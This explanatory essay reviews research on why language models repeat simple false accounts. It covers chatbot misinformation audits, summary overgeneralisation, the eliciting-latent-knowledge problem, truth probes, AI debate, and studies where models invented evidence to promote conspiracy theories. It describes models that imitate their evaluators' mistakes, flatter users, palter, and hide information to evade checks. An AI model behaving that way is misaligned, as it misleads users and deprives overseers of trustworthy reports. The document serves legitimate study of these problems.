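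Correcting an assumption doesn't always stop a model from using it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on health questions that rest on false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed the false assumption in 88% of cases but also accommodated it in 73%. If both figures cover the same answers, at least 61% did both. For example, a model might explain that a supplement doesn't cure an infection and then suggest a dose. GPT-5 also graded these answers, but the figures hardly changed when Claude Opus 4.5 graded them instead.

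GPT-5 would score 88% on a test that only checks for a correction, but 27% on one that penalises any accommodation. The model appears to have the correct information in most of these cases, but it often doesn't use that information in the rest of the answer, like the bushfire and capital-city models whose decisions didn't match their answers.

### NewsGuard's audits

News reports often cite audits by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites. It asks popular chatbots about false claims that are spreading online, and counts how often they repeat them:

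| Audit | Chatbots | Share of answers repeating a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 | More than 28% |
| May 2026 | 11 | No overall figure in the public summary |

Part of the rise in false answers, from 18% to 35% of prompts, came from chatbots refusing less often. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots gave no answer to 31% of prompts in August 2024 and answered every prompt a year later. Among the answers they gave, the share with false information therefore rose from 26% to 35%. If all the other answers were accurate, the share of prompts that got an accurate answer also rose, from 51% to 65%.

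Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. People who get a confident false answer may not look elsewhere, as they could if they got no answer. The 2024 chatbots may also have declined the hardest questions, in which case the quality of their answers may have changed less than these figures suggest.

NewsGuard blames web search for much of the increase. Earlier chatbots often declined to discuss recent events because their training data ended before those events. Chatbots with search can find pages about them, including pages that propagandists wrote for chatbots to find. A false story may be online for days before anyone publishes a correction, and until then a search may find only pages that support it, whether the story is simple or complicated.

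The audits are also small. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered only ten claims in January. Testing more chatbots doesn't fully make up for this, because they all get the same claims. Suppose the average claim fools 30% of chatbots, and the figure for a single claim is typically about 25 points above or below that. An average over ten claims would then typically be off by about 8 points. That is more than the drop from 35% to 28% between August 2025 and January 2026, so there may have been no real improvement.

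NewsGuard's audits have used neutral questions, leading questions that assume a false claim is true, and requests for help spreading the claim. Ordinary users make few such requests, and a chatbot that writes a false article on request may be obeying an instruction instead of making a factual error. A rate that combines all three kinds of prompt doesn't distinguish between the two.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells reliability ratings and information about false claims that AI companies can use to improve their products. Readers have to submit their contact details to download the full reports, and the download page invites them to ask about working with the company. This is a good reason to look for tests by others, though it doesn't make the results wrong. NewsGuard's May 2026 audit tested the same 11 chatbots on another ten claims, but the public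 summary gives no overall rate, so readers can't tell from it whether the problem has grown or shrunk since January.

### The NPR test of foreign propaganda

The American broadcaster NPR reached a more positive conclusion in a test it ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* covers 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story and put all 30 to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. All six could search the web.

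On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately, and reached the right conclusion. When asked the leading question of why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled, all six chatbots pointed out the false premise.

NPR describes these results as surprisingly good and NewsGuard presents its own as a warning, but their failure rates are similar. NPR found a rate of about a quarter, and NewsGuard found one of somewhat more than 28% in January. The rates don't measure quite the same thing, because NPR counted some partly accurate answers as failures. Meta AI, for instance, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and attributed it to a magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph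 that it had found no official confirmation.

NPR's main improvement was to compare chatbots with ordinary search. For this comparison, it counted a chatbot answer or AI summary as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search only if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed to debunk most of them. People who switch from search engines to chatbots may therefore see less of this propaganda, but those who read only the summary at the top may see more.

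Some of the results support NewsGuard's explanation that bad web pages are to blame. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper described by NPR that AI tools are less accurate when unreliable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and colleagues also found that adding fact-checks to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. Accurate text therefore seems to help both in training and in search.

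The language of the question can have a similar effect. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese-language media, and found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. The facts about a government are equally simple in either language, so the difference much more likely comes from which accounts people have published in each.

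NewsGuard chose the false stories and wrote the fact-checks for the NPR test, so the test is not fully independent of the audits. It also covers only 15 stories, all from propaganda campaigns. Google objected that such questions are rare and that some answers NPR counted as failures contained useful context.

### Summaries that drop the limits of a finding

A more direct test of simplicity is to give a model the true account and check whether the model oversimplifies it. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. The summaries came from ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

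Peters and Chin-Yee looked for summaries whose conclusions were broader than the original's. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in most of the 400 patients in a trial, all over 60. A summary could overgeneralise by saying that the drug "lowers blood pressure", which turns a past result for certain patients into a general fact. It could also turn the result into advice by saying that doctors should prescribe the drug.

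Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The odds that a summary would contain a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for models as for people. The ratio between the frequencies is smaller than the ratio between the odds. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would.

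Two of the four explanations are unlikely here, because the user has not suggested a false claim and the model is given the source, so it doesn't depend on a web search. Frequency in the training text can't fully explain the result, at least for new findings that few people have written about. But frequency could affect the form of the sentence, because "the drug lowers blood pressure" follows a much more common pattern than a sentence that includes every condition.

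Leaving out a condition makes a rule shorter, but listing the exceptions it gets wrong adds to the description length. A summary of one trial doesn't have to list those exceptions, because the paper has no data on patients outside the trial. "The drug lowers blood pressure" then appears to fit all the evidence and is shorter than the accurate version. The impetus rule has the same advantage for someone who has only watched books slide across a table.

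Still, the models may have cut conditions because summaries are supposed to be short. They may also have learned in post-training that raters like clear and confident sentences, which would fit the poorer results of newer models. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking for summaries as long as the original and by comparing each model before and after post-training. If a model still dropped the conditions from full-length summaries before post-training, a preference for simple rules would be a more plausible explanation.

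Some broad claims are true, which makes this error hard to correct. "Smoking causes lung cancer" leaves out the ages, countries and habits of the people in each study, but thousands of studies of different populations support it. A model that learned to attach every possible qualification would summarise a single drug trial more accurately, but it would also understate the evidence on smoking, as the tobacco companies did.

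## Why human feedback may not correct errors that humans share

If the people who rate a model's answers hold a misconception, they will reward answers that state it, which makes the model more likely to repeat it. It is harder to say what a model learns when its raters get every training question right but would be wrong about questions that come up later.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

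Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and covers the camera with a picture of it. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the system probably has to represent the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training such a system to report facts that it represents but people cannot observe.

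The obvious method is to add a second part, the reporter, and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, puts what the predictor represents as true into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree whenever the video shows what really happened, but after a well-hidden theft, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

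Manufactured doubt could also lead an honest reporter and a human simulator to give different answers. Suppose a model has read all 20 studies of a product, 14 of which found harm, but its judges have read only the six reassuring ones that the manufacturer sent them. An honest reporter would answer that the product is harmful, while a human simulator would answer that it seems safe, and the judges would rate the simulator higher.

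Even an honest reporter will repeat a false account if the model learned it in pretraining and represents it as true.

### Fifty wrong labels in a thousand

Suppose judges label 1,000 answers as right or wrong, and 50 of the labels are wrong because all the judges share a misconception, such as the belief that a ball leaving a curved tube keeps curving. If the model represents the correct answer to every question, the honest reporter disagrees with the labels 50 times and the human simulator never does. Christiano and colleagues point out that learning will favour the simulator if people make any such mistake, because the simulator copies the mistake.

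Description length measures this advantage. Listing which 50 of the 1,000 labels the honest reporter does not match takes about 290 bits, by the method that Roos used for white dots in a black picture. The simulator needs no such list, so the honest reporter gives the shorter description only if its rule is more than about 290 bits shorter than the simulator's. Collecting more labels of the same quality increases the simulator's advantage, because the list grows to about 2,900 bits with 10,000 labels.

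If all 1,000 labels are correct, neither reporter needs a list, and both get the same score. Only the learner's own bias, for example towards simpler rules, can then determine which reporter it learns.

The simulator gains an advantage only if the judges' mistakes are predictable. If the judges pressed the wrong button 50 times at random, the simulator could not predict when, and it would disagree with the labels as often as the honest reporter. Developers can remove many random mistakes by taking a majority vote among several judges, but voting can make a shared error more common.

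Results from Lombrozo's experiment with alien diseases illustrate how majority voting can make an error less common or more common. When the odds were ten to one against a single disease, 39% of students chose it, but a majority of 11 independent voters with the same error rate would choose it only about 22% of the time. When the odds were two to one against it, 67% of students chose it, and a majority of 11 such voters would choose it about 88% of the time. A model could therefore learn a preference for fewer causes from its human judges, even if nothing in the training procedure itself favours simple explanations.

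### Which reporter is simpler

When the labels contain no mistakes, one might expect training to find the honest reporter, because it only has to translate the predictor's representation into human terms, while a human simulator has to include a whole model of how people understand the world. For example, a predictor might represent what is at each point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A short rule that checks which region contains the diamond can translate between the two.

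Christiano and colleagues fear that the honest reporter will lose this advantage as predictors become more capable. If a predictor represents the world as physical fields, reporting how many people are in a room requires rules for translating fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, and eventually molecules into people. The simulator instead has to describe the human view of the world, which stays the same size however complicated the predictor becomes. Suppose that view takes 10,000 bits to describe and each layer of translation takes 3,000. The honest reporter is then simpler than the simulator with three layers, at 9,000 bits, but not with four, at 12,000.

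A language model may need even less computation to simulate people, because it has already learned to predict what they write. But translation probably also takes little computation for most of the subjects where simple false accounts are common, because a model that learned about smoking, species and falling objects from human text has presumably learned the human concepts as well. For these subjects, mistaken labels are therefore a stronger reason for concern than the computation that translation requires.

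There is also some evidence that models don't simply copy their teachers' mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier experiments in which researchers trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The strong model avoided some of the weaker model's errors but not all of them. One explanation is that the strong model was already so familiar with the correct rule that it was simpler than the rule behind the errors. The errors that remained may be those that follow a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user.

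### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the argument mathematically. It describes the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. A model observes some of the variables and answers questions about the values of others. An evaluator makes its best guess at each value, and the model scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 if it doesn't.

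An answer is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world. In one of their examples, a football referee relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time, and makes a wrong offside call because the linesman made a mistake. The referee's call is honest but not true. Friedl and colleagues prove that the honest answer and the true one coincide for a sufficiently capable model whose observations are enough to settle the question. They then prove two results about training:

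1. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model with the best possible score simulates the evaluator.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between models with the best possible score.

The second result is the impossibility theorem. Its proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, the same answers achieve both. A model that matches the evaluator in every possible situation therefore gets a perfect score in training, and an indifferent method may select it. When the evaluator later makes a mistake, the model makes it too.

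For example, suppose an engineer correctly labels thousands of short programs as working or faulty. Later the model has to judge a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest model would label the program faulty, while a simulator would label it working. The engineer's labels could not have distinguished the two models.

Several assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and every question refers clearly to one of them. The theorem therefore shows that the difficulty would remain even if nobody had to translate between the model's variables and the developers'. The first result also requires that the model's answer doesn't affect anything else that determines its score, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that changes its judge's opinion.

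The theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest model, but a method that did so 999 times out of 1,000 would still be consistent with it. We can't tell from the theorem how often training goes wrong. Real training also starts from a particular pretrained model and finds some solutions more easily than others, and this bias could favour either honesty or simulation.

The theorem also applies only to training that depends solely on a model's behaviour. A method that examined how the model produces its answers might distinguish an honest reporter from a simulator even when both give the same answers.

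### Penalties for simulating people

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit behind the vault example, offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including 24 honourable mentions, the awards totalled $274,000. Many proposals would penalise a feature that simulators seem likely to have and honest reporters seem likely to lack. The table lists some of these penalties, along with similar ones from Christiano and colleagues, and a way around each.

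| What the penalty discourages | Why it might catch a simulator | How a simulator might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to contain a human view of the world | Translating a very unfamiliar predictor may be even more complex |
| Long computation | It has to reason as a person would, while an honest reporter can reuse the predictor's work | The human reasoning needed for the training questions may be quick to imitate |
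| Inconsistent answers | It reports tampering that people can see but not very similar tampering that they can't | It may learn to tell stories that pass the consistency checks |
| Sudden changes of answer | Its answer flips as soon as a theft becomes invisible | The predictor's own state may jump too, for example if it adds "not" to a sentence |
| Answers that don't help a second AI system | Its answers carry little information about the predictor's state | It may hide information in claims that people can't check |

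The failures in the last column are thought experiments, and nobody has observed them in a trained model. The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that would work in every case, so it rejected a proposal if it could describe one plausible situation where the proposal failed. A penalty that fails for a predictor with very unfamiliar concepts might still work for a language model that answers questions about smoking. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising long computation than about most of their other ideas. They could not rule out a set of training questions hard enough that answering honestly would take less computation than the alternative.

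Most of these proposals were designed to break a tie between reporters with equal scores. If the judges share a misconception, the honest reporter scores lower than the simulator, and the proposals would have to make up the difference. In the example with 50 mistaken labels, the penalty has to lower the simulator's score by more than the honest reporter loses by disagreeing with the judges 50 times.

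### Better-informed judges

Developers can also separate the two reporters by using judges who have more information. Someone who secretly tampers with the vault's camera can correctly label a video that would fool everyone else. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer will label these videos incorrectly. Similarly, a developer could give some judges all 20 studies of a product instead of the manufacturer's six. Debates between models can also inform judges.

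Correcting a few labels may not be enough. Suppose experts review some of the 1,000 labels and correct every mistake they find. If they correct 10 of the 50 errors, the honest reporter still fails to match the other 40, while a simulator of the original judges fails to match only the 10 corrected labels. The honest reporter matches more labels than the simulator only once the experts have corrected more than 25. If they pick labels at random, they would have to review about half of all 1,000. They could review far fewer by starting with the subjects people tend to get wrong, which research on folk science could help them identify.

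Training might also produce a reporter that simulates the experts. Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that reasons as well as possible within human concepts and checks for every trick a person could think of. It would label all the tampered videos correctly but still miss a trick that nobody could understand. This matters less for most false accounts in circulation, because a simulator of well-informed experts would answer correctly.

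### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training, which keeps the flawed feedback but adds a description of the judge to each training example. After training, the developer describes an ideal judge in the prompt, hoping the model will answer as that judge would want.

The first test concerned political bias. Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each answer with its viewpoint. When they asked for unbiased answers, the model scored 64.8% for even-handedness. The score was 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented slightly less than half of the drop. One Claude model wrote the training answers and another graded the results, which may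 have raised the scores.

The second test was closer to a question of truth. Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and the training sometimes rewarded it for agreeing with a wrong answer. Each label stated how suggestible the judge was. When the prompt described a judge who was not suggestible, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. Results varied widely between runs. Six of the nine learned to follow the labels, and the other three remained sycophantic.

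This test was easier than correcting a misconception that every judge holds. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting it, depending on how suggestible the judge was. Rejecting it therefore earned more with the less suggestible judges. The model could learn this pattern, and only had to extend it to a judge stricter than any in training. If every judge believes that the ball keeps curving, the model has no such pattern to learn.

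The Alignment Research Center had raised a related objection to proposals that tag each label with the quality of its evaluator. A model might learn how the labels vary with the tag and then behave badly when given a tag that never occurred in training. The three failed runs don't show that this happened, but the tests are too small to rule it out in harder cases.

### Reading truth from internal states

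If two models can give the same answers for different reasons, it makes sense to look inside them. Researchers do this with truth probes, such as those Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts. With a probe, they might find that a model represents one answer as true while giving another.

Experiments with role-play provide some support for this. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past. One was Charles Darwin, whose contemporaries believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. After training on 300 answers in character, the model played each role convincingly, but the probe's score for false claims that the characters would have believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. A human simulator also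 gives answers that someone else would believe, so a probe might detect it in the same way.

But the scores are hard to interpret. After this training, the false claims that the characters would have believed scored 0.43, and only a small part of that came from the training. They seem to have scored higher on the probe than ordinary false statements even before it, perhaps because people once asserted them so often. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that probes may measure how coherent or likely a statement is, which would be a serious flaw when a falsehood is common.

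Probes also can't reveal a truth that the model doesn't represent. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents, standard probes tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the correct ones as false. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such limits. A model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model. In the small models tested, using internal activity improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best prediction from features of the question.

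The labels used to train probes also come from human knowledge, which may differ from what the model represents, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A probe trained on the 1,000 labels in the earlier example would learn from 50 that reflect the judges' misconception.

Developers could avoid this by training the probe on undisputed facts and using it on disputed ones, but what a probe learns on one kind of question may not apply to another. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal differences between right and wrong answers on school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a test made up of common misconceptions. In two of three small models, the differences for the three tests were almost unrelated. The pattern from the science questions carried over to similar exam subjects but not to TruthfulQA.

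### Misconceptions that experts can already correct

Correcting many popular misconceptions requires none of these methods. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) gives examples that psychologists have debunked, such as the beliefs that people are either left-brained or right-brained, that handwriting reveals personality, and that lie detectors are accurate. A developer who worries that ordinary raters will approve of these claims can have psychologists rate the answers. If the model represents the facts correctly, an honest reporter and a simulator of psychologists would give the same answers to these questions, so it doesn't matter here which one training produces.

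The same applies to most folk science and to well-investigated conspiracy theories. The main difficulty is knowing which questions to send to which experts, since raters who share a misconception won't notice that they need help. A model trained on labels for 50 known myths may also still repeat a 51st if it learns each correction separately.

Manufactured doubt is harder to deal with because it can mislead the experts too. The tobacco industry sent its 1954 pamphlet to many doctors, the people a developer would normally choose to check answers about smoking and cancer.

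## Trials of debate, dialogue and truth constraints with human participants

People judging a claim are harder to mislead when they know more, and language models can provide information that these judges lack. A judge can have a dialogue with one model or watch two models debate opposing answers. Researchers have tested both methods with human participants, mostly on conspiracy theories and scientific claims.

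### Answering a short falsehood at length

The claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people fits in one sentence. A rebuttal has to explain what the claim leaves out, such as what the white trails behind aircraft consist of and why some last longer than others. The false account has a short description length because it doesn't list its exceptions, which a rebuttal has to include.

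The answer also has to address each person's own reasons. Suppose a theory has 20 supporting claims, each taking a sentence to make and a paragraph to answer. A leaflet answering them all would run to 20 paragraphs, and a reader who relied on only three of the claims might give up before reaching the relevant answers. In a conversation, the reader can name those three claims and get just the three paragraphs that answer them.

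In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which argued against the evidence they gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. Costello, quoted by Neuroscience News, describes the model's rebuttals in each round as page-long and highly detailed. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

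Detailed rebuttals need facts, and few are available in the first days after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and one after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each took place within 11 days of the event, with 472 and 1,042 participants respectively, all of whom believed a conspiracy theory about it. Some talked for an average of 6.9 minutes with a Gemini model that tried to change their minds. Others read a list of 15 checked facts or argued with the model about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

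Compared with the conversation about pets, the conversation about the theory lowered belief by 7.0 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, or a little under 0.4 standard deviations. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts than it did with older theories. It more often stressed how little anyone knew, asked questions and recommended reliable sources.

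Telling people "nobody knows yet" is honest in the first week, but it can reduce belief in a conspiracy theory that later proves true. Tobacco companies said something similar about cancer for decades.

Evidence of a lasting effect is mixed. When a second gunman threatened Trump two months later, participants in the earlier conversations had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. But the Kirk conversations had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later.

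### Arguing for the theory instead

Talking to a model can also make people believe a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. An automated fact-check classed about 91% of the theories as false.

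The typical conversation lasted just over five minutes in the first three experiments and nearly ten in the fourth, which compared several newer models.

| Experiment and model | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
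| 3: GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, arguing for a theory and arguing against it had about equal effects. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, because standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant rated the theory about chemicals from aircraft 49, then 99 after GPT-4o supported it with invented evidence.

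Lying more did not make the models more persuasive. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, although it made fewer than half as many false claims per hundred.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it had instructions to do so. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in most of the rest. As a result, belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly resists such instructions, though the other three developers had not.

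In the first two experiments, people rated the model that argued for the theory more highly than the one that argued against it. In the first, the model arguing for the theory scored 6.15 out of 10 for telling them something new and 4.11 out of 5 for the strength of its arguments, while the model arguing against it scored 5.14 and 3.84. They also found the model arguing for the theory more collaborative. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result for all four experiments combined, but this contradicts the abstract and may be a mistake. If the ratings in the first two experiments are typical, a developer who trained a model on them would reward it for misleading people. Part of the reason for the ratings may be that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against a theory was also disagreeing with them.

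Some results favour the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. After the model had promoted a theory, a second conversation in which a model corrected the false claims brought belief down to 5.8 points below where it had started. The person whose belief had reached 99 went down to 10. But these people learned immediately that the model might have deceived them, and the correcting model had the full transcript, whereas someone misled by a chatbot at home usually gets neither an immediate warning nor a correction based on the full conversation.

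People's writing may change less than their beliefs. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs from chatbots will be less common in future training text than among people.

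### What a truth constraint changes

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. This truth constraint cut the increase in belief by almost two thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and had little effect on the model's success in arguing against theories. Other differences between the experiments could also have affected the comparison. The new instructions removed the permission to invent evidence, and the participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second experiment.

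The constraint worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't try, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it gave accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the others, it argued for the theory but was only 64% as persuasive as the unconstrained model. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the first effect. Their figures suggest the second effect was at least as important, since it accounts for roughly 4 of the 7 points.

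The model still had many ways to mislead people with accurate statements. In the most accurate quarter of conversations, promotion raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the averages for all conversations. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, as the manufacturer did when it sent only its six reassuring studies.

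For example, a model could list the four failures on the night of the blackout without mentioning how often each happens on an ordinary night. Checking each sentence wouldn't catch this, so the constraint would have to cover the overall impression as well. A developer could require the model to give the strongest evidence against its conclusion, but none of the four experiments tested this.

A truth constraint also can't supply facts that a model lacks. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model was supposed to be correcting people's beliefs but wrongly told them that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because its training data ended before the shooting.

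Someone also has to decide what counts as accurate. In the third experiment, GPT-4o judged accuracy as it wrote. A model with web search later scored its claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 40 as false. If the two models shared a misconception, neither would have caught it. A human fact-checker, like the one in the 2024 trial, might catch it, but could also share the misconception.

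Deciding what counts as accurate is hardest for disputed claims. Participants raised, for example, the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists and intelligence agencies have disagreed about. "Accurate" could mean that a claim matches an official finding, the view of most experts, or the pages that a search returns, and a well-funded campaign to spread doubt can influence all three.

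Who imposes the constraint also matters. A company that runs a chatbot on someone else's model usually writes the instructions, and can leave the constraint out if it wants to mislead people. Resistance that comes from training, as GPT-5.2's seems to, is harder to remove, but it leaves the decision about accuracy to the developer.

### Two models before a human judge

An opponent can mention what a truthful but selective speaker leaves out. If one model cites only the six reassuring studies out of 20, a second model arguing the other side has an incentive to cite the other 14. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using such debates to supervise AI systems, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to refute.

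Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is correct about half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) points out that a judge who sees no contrary evidence in this setup can't tell whether none exists or a dishonest adviser is hiding it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier trial with human debaters, 52% of judges' mistakes with a single adviser involved failing to get key evidence from a dishonest one.

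Debate protects judges less against misconceptions they already hold. In the same trial, 29% of the mistakes in debates involved a dishonest debater appealing to a judge's false intuition, compared with 24% of the mistakes with a single adviser.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore chose judges by their prior beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges rated claims as true or false before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions. Each session took about 11 minutes, and there were 448 sessions of each kind.

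| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser | Advantage of debate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points, which could be chance |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate improved both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over a single adviser was larger for mainstream judges because the adviser made their judgements worse. When a judge was right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, 60% of mainstream judges changed their minds, compared with 39% of sceptics. The sceptics may have changed their minds less often because they were slower to trust a lone adviser.

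The human judges saw only claims about COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims only with model judges, so the trial doesn't show whether debate helps people resist manufactured doubt about the climate.

In a later trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on less familiar topics, using ten scientific and technological developments. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group had started below chance, so it finished only about 9 points ahead despite gaining 16.

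This trial also tested whether debate can correct a coherent error. Someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will get many questions about them wrong, and ideally a debate on one question would correct their answers to the rest. Carro and colleagues asked people a different question from the one they had seen debated, and 58.4% answered correctly. The uncertainty range was 49% to 67%, so the debate may not have helped.

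Combining several judges' answers after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, gave the best result, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve results.

### Judges who respond to style

The hope that truth has an advantage in debate depends on judges responding to evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy, or repeating an early point as an anchor. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study included only tricks that had changed at least one language model's verdict, so the average trick may have less effect.

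Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than the benefit of debate in the COVID-19 trial. But there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so some of the gap may come from differences between the stories. If the order does matter this much, a short false claim that comes first has an advantage over its long rebuttal.

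Focusing on physical evidence may help judges. Among those who explained their decisions, the ones who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been better judges anyway, so a trial would have to ask people to look for such evidence and see whether their accuracy improves.

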